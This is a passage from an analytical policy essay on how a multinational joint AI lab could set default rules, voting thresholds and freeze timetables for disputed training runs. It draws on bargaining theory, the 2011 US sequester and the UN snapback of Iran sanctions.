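In the example of A and C, the two would lose 80 units by failing to agree under dissolution, compared with 50 under a freeze. Dissolution therefore gives them more reason to agree, and many negotiators believe that people will agree if failure hurts enough. But dissolution reduces their expected loss only if it makes deadlock less than five-eighths as likely as it is under a freeze. If they would deadlock 40% of the time under a freeze, they would have to do so less than 25% of the time under dissolution.

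The United States tried a painful default in the Budget Control Act of 2011. The act set up a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats from Congress, which needed seven votes to recommend at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress didn't adopt at least $1.2 trillion in savings, automatic spending cuts would make up the difference. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes, so that both parties had something to lose.

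The committee announced in November 2011 that it had failed. The cuts were due to start in January 2013, but Congress postponed them until March. They came to about $85 billion for the budget year. In December 2013, Congress partly reversed them for the next two years.

The default cuts were painful, but apparently each party preferred them to the other's terms. Republicans had resisted higher taxes, and Democrats had resisted large benefit cuts without higher taxes. A default puts pressure on a member only if it is worse than the deal on offer, and the two parties' offers were far apart. The default cuts were also more than a year away when the committee failed, with an election in between, so both parties could hope to change them later.

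Painful defaults do sometimes produce agreement. The European Community reached one in 1984, when it was running out of money. But the threat of bankruptcy produced only a short-term fix, which left the incentive to overproduce in place. Members about to lose a joint lab might similarly agree to whatever got them past the deadline, such as a vague safety condition that each government could interpret in its own way.

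The effect of a default also depends on the voting rule. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) examines groups that negotiate over how to divide a resource. If a round ends without agreement, the talks may break down, and each player then receives a fixed payoff, which can differ between players. In theory, a higher disagreement payoff always helps a player if the group must be unanimous, but it can leave the player worse off under majority rule.

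A simplified version shows why. Three members divide 100 units, and one of them, chosen at random, makes a single final offer. If the offer fails, one member gets 40 and the other two get 10 each. Under unanimity, either of those two would have to offer the first member at least 40 to win its vote. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one other vote and seeks it from a member who would accept 10.

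| Rule | Strong member's average if its disagreement payoff is 10 | If it is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| Two of three must agree | 33.3 | 30 |

Miller and colleagues also tested their theory in the laboratory, with groups of three players under majority and unanimity rules. The results broadly supported several of the predictions, but not all. Playing for money in a laboratory is very different from negotiating over national security, but the experiment does suggest that founders should choose the default and the voting threshold together.

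In the nine-member lab, a freeze would give C little bargaining power if no other member wanted one, because the others could find six votes for a deal without C. To block a deal, C would need three allies.

### Would members carry out the threat?

Suppose the treaty prescribes dissolution and the deadline is an hour away. If the lab dissolves, A gets 20 and C gets nothing. If they suspend the rule and let the run continue, A gets 40 and C gets 10. Both prefer to continue, so they will suspend the rule. If they can foresee this from the beginning, they will negotiate as though the default were continuation, and the split will be 65–35 instead of 60–40, so the threat to end the lab will have had no effect.

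With nine members, suspending the rule would take six votes. Four members who preferred dissolution, perhaps because they expected to keep the chips and hire the staff, could make sure it happened. The threat of dissolution is most credible when some members want it, but those members are also under the least pressure to compromise.

A threat to leave the lab works differently, because the member has to choose to carry it out. In Muthoo's house sale, a rival buyer's offer of £62,000 raises the price above £60,000, but an offer of £59,000 doesn't, because the owner would be foolish to take it. Similarly, if A would get 35 units from a deal under a freeze but only 30 by leaving, C can ignore A's threats to leave. If A could get 45 by leaving, C would have to offer A at least that much, and C's share would fall from 65 to 55.

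A threat to leave doesn't become more believable when leaving would hurt the other side more. Muthoo imagines a thief who has stolen $1 million and is caught by a corrupt policeman. They split the money equally, however long the prison sentence would be, because the policeman would get nothing by reporting the thief. A state that would lose by leaving has the same problem, even if its departure would ruin the lab.

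Governments may try to make their threats believable by promising voters that they won't give way. Muthoo notes that the government with more to lose by breaking its promise usually gets the better deal. But if both governments would lose too much by breaking their promises, neither can accept a compromise and the talks end in stalemate. A painful default encourages such promises, since each government may expect the other to back down first.

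Members can also bluff about how much they would mind the default. Suppose A can make C one final offer. C claims that a freeze is worth 60 units to it, but the true figure may be 20. If A offers 60, C accepts either way and A keeps 40. An offer of 20 leaves A with 80 if C is bluffing, but with only its freeze payoff of 10 if C is telling the truth. The low offer is better for A if it thinks the chance of a bluff is more than three-sevenths, about 43%. But if C is telling the truth, the low offer deadlocks the lab even though both members could have gained from a deal.

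A harsher default would make A more careful. If a freeze left A with a loss of 40 instead of a gain of 10, A would make the low offer only if it thought a bluff was more than 67% likely. This is the best argument for a harsh default, because it makes deadlock less likely even when members don't trust one another. But the harsh default hurts A, while C collects 60 whether or not it was bluffing. If C knows that A fears the default, it has a strong reason to exaggerate.

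A delay can show whether a member is bluffing. Muthoo explains that costly delays such as strikes let one side prove something the other wouldn't take on trust. A union that strikes for two months, for example, has shown that it can bear the cost. A freeze reveals much less if it gives the objectors what they want and they lose little from it. Founders could make an objection more informative by having every member keep paying its share of the cost of the idle chips. At the earlier illustrative cost of $144 million for 30 days, nine equal shares would be $16 million each. A rich state could afford this much more easily than a poor one, so the shares would have to reflect what each government can pay.

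## Can different decisions and stages have different defaults?

The founders of a joint lab could choose a different default for each kind of decision, let the result of a safety test determine the default, or have it change as a dispute goes on. In each case, somebody has to decide which default applies, and members who care about the outcome will try to influence that choice.

### Is it an update or a new release?

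The treaty could keep deployed models in service during a dispute but hold back new releases. After a five-to-four vote in the hypothetical nine-member lab, customers could keep using the old model while the new one remained unreleased.

Changes to a model already in service, such as giving it internet access or another week of reinforcement learning, can be hard to classify as updates or new releases. Managers would normally decide because they know the most about the changes, but they could get a disputed model to the public by calling it an update. If the objectors decided instead, they could delay a security fix by calling it a new release.

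If the members vote on whether a change is an update or a new release, they can deadlock on that vote instead. If a change counts as an update unless six of the nine members disagree, any four can get a new model released as an update. If it counts as a new release unless six disagree, any four can block a routine fix. A technical panel with an odd number of experts could decide by simple majority, but the members would have to appoint it before they knew which cases it would get.

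Measurable limits leave less to anyone's judgement. The treaty could count a change as a new release if it adds a tool or uses more than, say, 1% of the compute that trained the original model. Managers might then make ten updates of 0.9% each, so the lab should add up the compute used for all changes since the members last voted. The lab could issue security fixes immediately and have them reviewed afterwards.

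### Who decides that a model has failed a test?

If test results set the default, training would continue through a disagreement unless the model failed a safety test, and a failure would freeze the run. This gives power to whoever chooses the tests and the pass marks. Supporters of the run could choose easy tests, or let staff train the model on similar problems. Objectors could keep adding tests until the model failed one. Even a harmless model with a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

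If the lab repeated each failed test and froze the run only after a second failure, that chance would fall to about 5%. But the lab would also miss more real dangers. A test that catches a dangerous model 90% of the time would catch it twice in a row only 81% of the time. The founders would need to set the number of tests and the rule for repeating them, as well as the pass marks.

Like an authorised envelope, a set of tests can miss dangers that nobody foresaw. The founders could therefore let a member freeze a run by declaring that it sees a serious danger. The members who wanted to proceed would then have to win a vote to lift the freeze. The UN Security Council adopted a similar rule for its sanctions on Iran.

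### How did the Iran "snapback" work?

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In return, the UN Security Council agreed in Resolution 2231 to lift its sanctions on Iran. The Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Resolution 2231 reversed this default through a mechanism known as snapback. According to the UN, a participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

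France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) used the mechanism on 28 August 2025. In a letter earlier that month, the E3 (2025) had accused Iran of holding more than 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed. On 19 September the Council voted nine to four, with two abstentions, against a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later it rejected an extension of the sanctions relief by the same margin, according to the UN. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

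The reversed default decided the outcome. If the nine states that voted against sanctions relief had instead proposed new sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed them. Under snapback, Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning, and Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed any resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. The ordinary route has achieved much less. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, referred Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* reports that observers have seen the referral as largely symbolic, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

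Snapback also let the complaining state decide whether a breach was significant. According to the UN's record of the September 2025 debate, the British representative said a participant only had to notify the Council of an issue that the participant "believes constitutes significant non-performance". On that reading, no court or inspector had to agree first. A joint lab with the same rule could stop a run quickly, but one government could also stop it on a pretext.

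### Did everyone accept that the sanctions were back?

Iran, Russia and China still deny that the sanctions returned. In a joint letter that the UN circulated, they argued that the E3 had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not completed the deal's dispute procedure. Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) added that UN officials had no authority to declare the sanctions restored, and that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had expired on 18 October 2025. The E3 and the United States consider the sanctions binding, and the UN Secretariat has treated them as back in force.

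The United States had already tried to use the mechanism in August 2020, but most of the Council dismissed the attempt because the United States had left the deal in 2018, according to Security Council Report (2025), which follows the Council's work. A joint lab could avoid some disputes over who may object by tying that right to something easy to check, such as current membership. If the right also depended on good conduct, any freeze could turn into an argument about the objecting member's record.

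The dispute has badly weakened enforcement. The sanctions came back without a vote, but monitoring them requires several more decisions. The Council has to agree on the experts who investigate violations, and it had failed to do so for a year (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026). Diplomats say China and Russia rejected eight candidates, according to *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (The National, 2026). The committee that oversees the sanctions also has no chair, so it can't operate.

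On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to renew the expert panel's mandate, although eleven states voted for it. A year earlier only nine states had opposed sanctions relief, yet the sanctions returned because that was the default unless the Council voted otherwise. The panel's mandate, by contrast, ended unless the Council renewed it.

*US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States now wants a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. Meanwhile, states that reject the snapback can act as if it never happened. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reports that the US has accused Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of one of the restored resolutions.

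A joint lab could run into the same difficulty. If a freeze began automatically but the members still had to agree on who would inspect the machines, opponents of the freeze could block the appointment of inspectors. The founders could name the inspectors in advance and keep their mandate in force until six members voted to end it. A host state might also claim that the freeze had not been triggered and continue training. If the technology worked, expiring chip licences would stop the machines even if that dispute was unresolved.

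Snapback's effect on Iran's behaviour is harder to judge. Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits since 2019, so the threat of renewed sanctions evidently didn't keep it within them. But by then the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions, which gave Iran less reason to comply. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a longer war began in February 2026. Nobody can separate the effect of the UN sanctions from the effects of these events.

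### A 60-day timetable

A default can also change with time. Under the MIRI drafts, for example, an emergency limit lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A joint lab might freeze a disputed run for 60 days and then resume it within its authorised envelope or dissolve the lab.

Suppose the nine members split five to four halfway through the 87-day run on 100,000 chips. A speaks for the five who want speed, and C for the four who want caution. The costs are based on the earlier illustrative rate of $4.8 million a day.

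| Day | What happens | Cost of idle chips so far | What A wants | What C wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Engineers save and stop the run | None | A narrow question for the testers | A broad question for the testers |
| 14 | An independent technical finding is due | $67 million | One objector to change its vote | Two supporters to change their votes |
| 15 to 59 | Members negotiate | $4.8 million more each day | To hold out for better terms | To settle before day 60 |
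| 60 | The final step takes effect | $288 million | The run to resume | The freeze to last longer |

**Day 0.** The freeze begins when a member objects, and the members then dispute what the testers should find out. A might ask whether the saved checkpoint can break into a computer network, which testers can probably answer in two weeks. C might ask whether the finished model could be dangerous, which they probably can't answer in that time. Whoever words the question therefore has a lot of influence over the finding, so the founders would do better to word it themselves.

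If the finding on day 14 is reassuring, the run can restart as soon as one of the four objectors changes its vote. If it is alarming, two of the five supporters must change theirs to reach the six votes needed to stop the run for good. But the checkpoint may be too immature to settle the matter, and then the vote will probably stay at five to four.

The finding might also be late. As with the tests in an authorised envelope, whichever side gains from a missed deadline has a reason to cause it, and A could easily do so if it hosts the machines. The panel could get a short extension and publish the names of those who held it up, though a government that badly wanted delay might accept the embarrassment.

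From day 15 to day 59, members' behaviour depends on what will happen on day 60. If the run will resume, A only has to wait, while C has to win concessions such as extra tests before then. If the lab will dissolve, C is in a hurry to reach an agreement because it expects to get nothing from the break-up. A would lose too, but if it hosts the chips, it can prepare by offering jobs to the lab's engineers.

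If the vote is still five to four on day 60, either the lab closes or the run resumes and finishes around day 104. C can't prolong the freeze, because changing the timetable takes six votes.

### Who gains from waiting?

Members can work out their bargaining positions by reasoning backwards from day 60. On day 59 they compare an offer with the final step, because the freeze is about to end. In the earlier example of a 100-unit benefit, A would get 65 units from a last-minute deal if the alternative was continuation, and 60 if it was dissolution. With an open-ended freeze, A would get 35.

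On day 0, then, A knows that it can get 65 or 60 by waiting, minus whatever it loses through the delay. Suppose A would lose 6 units over 60 days and C would lose 2. If the final step is continuation, waiting would leave A with 59 units and C with 33. Agreeing at once would save those 8 units. If they split the saving equally, A gets 63 and C gets 37.

| Rule | A and C if they settle on day 59, before the cost of waiting | A and C if they settle on day 0 |
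|---|---|---|
| Freeze with no time limit | No final step | 35 and 65 |
| 60-day freeze, then continuation | 65 and 35 | 63 and 37 |
| 60-day freeze, then dissolution | 60 and 40 | 58 and 42 |
| 60-day freeze, then limited continuation | 50 and 50 | 48 and 52 |

The last row assumes that if the sides can't agree, the run may resume only until its next safety test, and that this is worth 25 units to each side. Like the other payoffs, this figure is invented.

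A time limit therefore changes who gains from waiting. C benefits from an open-ended freeze and can turn down any offer below 65 units. If the freeze has an end date, C may be better off accepting 37. A state that agreed to a 60-day freeze because it sounded cautious might have given away most of its bargaining power in the clause setting out what happens when the 60 days end.

The length of the freeze matters much less than the final step. If losses from waiting grew in proportion to time, A would lose 24 units and C would lose 8 from a 240-day freeze followed by continuation. A would still get 57 units from a deal on day 0, only 6 fewer than with a 60-day freeze. This assumes that both sides can hold out that long, which a government that expected to lose an election on day 100 might not be able to do.

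With dissolution as the final step, A and C would still prefer to suspend the rule and resume the run, as in the earlier example. C couldn't get A to agree to a longer freeze instead, because A gets 20 units from dissolution and only 10 from a freeze.

The founders could instead make the final step depend on the technical finding. If the model passed, the run would resume on day 60. If it failed, the freeze would last until six members voted to end it. If we ignore losses from waiting, A would get 65 units and C 35 after a pass, and the amounts would be swapped after a failure. With a 70% chance of a pass, A could expect 0.7 × 65 + 0.3 × 35 = 56 units and C could expect 44.

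This ties the outcome more closely to evidence than a fixed final step does, but it also makes the finding worth 30 units to each side. That would give governments a strong reason to lobby the testers or get friendly experts appointed. Members could reduce the temptation by settling before day 14, before either side knows the result.

### How could members exploit the clock?

Objectors could replace one long freeze with many short ones. Suppose any four members can start a 14-day freeze whenever a safety test is due, and a test is due after each tenth of the compute is used. Nine tests come before the end of the run. Freezing at every one would add 126 days to an 87-day run and leave chips idle at a cost of about $605 million, although each freeze would look modest on its own.

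A cap on total frozen days would prevent this. But if objectors used up their days on minor complaints, they would have none left when a real danger appeared. The cap could exclude freezes that follow a failed test. For other objections, the lab could require new evidence each time after the first.

Extensions are open to similar abuse. In August 2025 Russia circulated a proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months, with a possible further extension. According to Security Council Report, the Council would have suspended substantive discussion of how states were carrying out the Iran deal during that time. The E3 had also offered Iran an extension, but only if it resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned to serious negotiations. Britain said Iran had not met these conditions. A lab could likewise grant extra time only for a specific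 task, such as finishing a test already under way, because a general extension for more talks would be much easier to renew indefinitely.

An expiry date can also provoke a dispute. The E3 formally complained about Iran's breaches in January 2020, then suspended the process. They did not trigger snapback until 51 days before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. Snapback takes 30 days, so it would not have finished in time if they had started it after 18 September. They may have had other reasons to act that summer, but the approaching deadline made it risky to wait longer.

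In a joint lab, a member unsure about a training run might similarly object in the run's last week, only because its right to object was about to expire. The founders could let members object to the finished model's deployment on the same grounds. A doubtful member could then let training finish without giving up its chance to stop deployment.

Outside deadlines are harder to control. A run that is half finished when the freeze starts needs about 104 days for the freeze and the remaining training. If the lab's lease on its chips ends in 100 days, objectors can prevent the run from finishing on those chips, even though the treaty says it will resume. The lab could buy an option to extend the lease, and pause the time limits on the members' own approvals during a freeze.

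Supporters of a run can also exploit the timetable. If continuation on day 60 also applied to runs that members had never approved, any four members could start a new run by proposing it, defeating the motion to reject it and waiting 60 days. Continuation as a final step must therefore apply only to work that six members have already approved.
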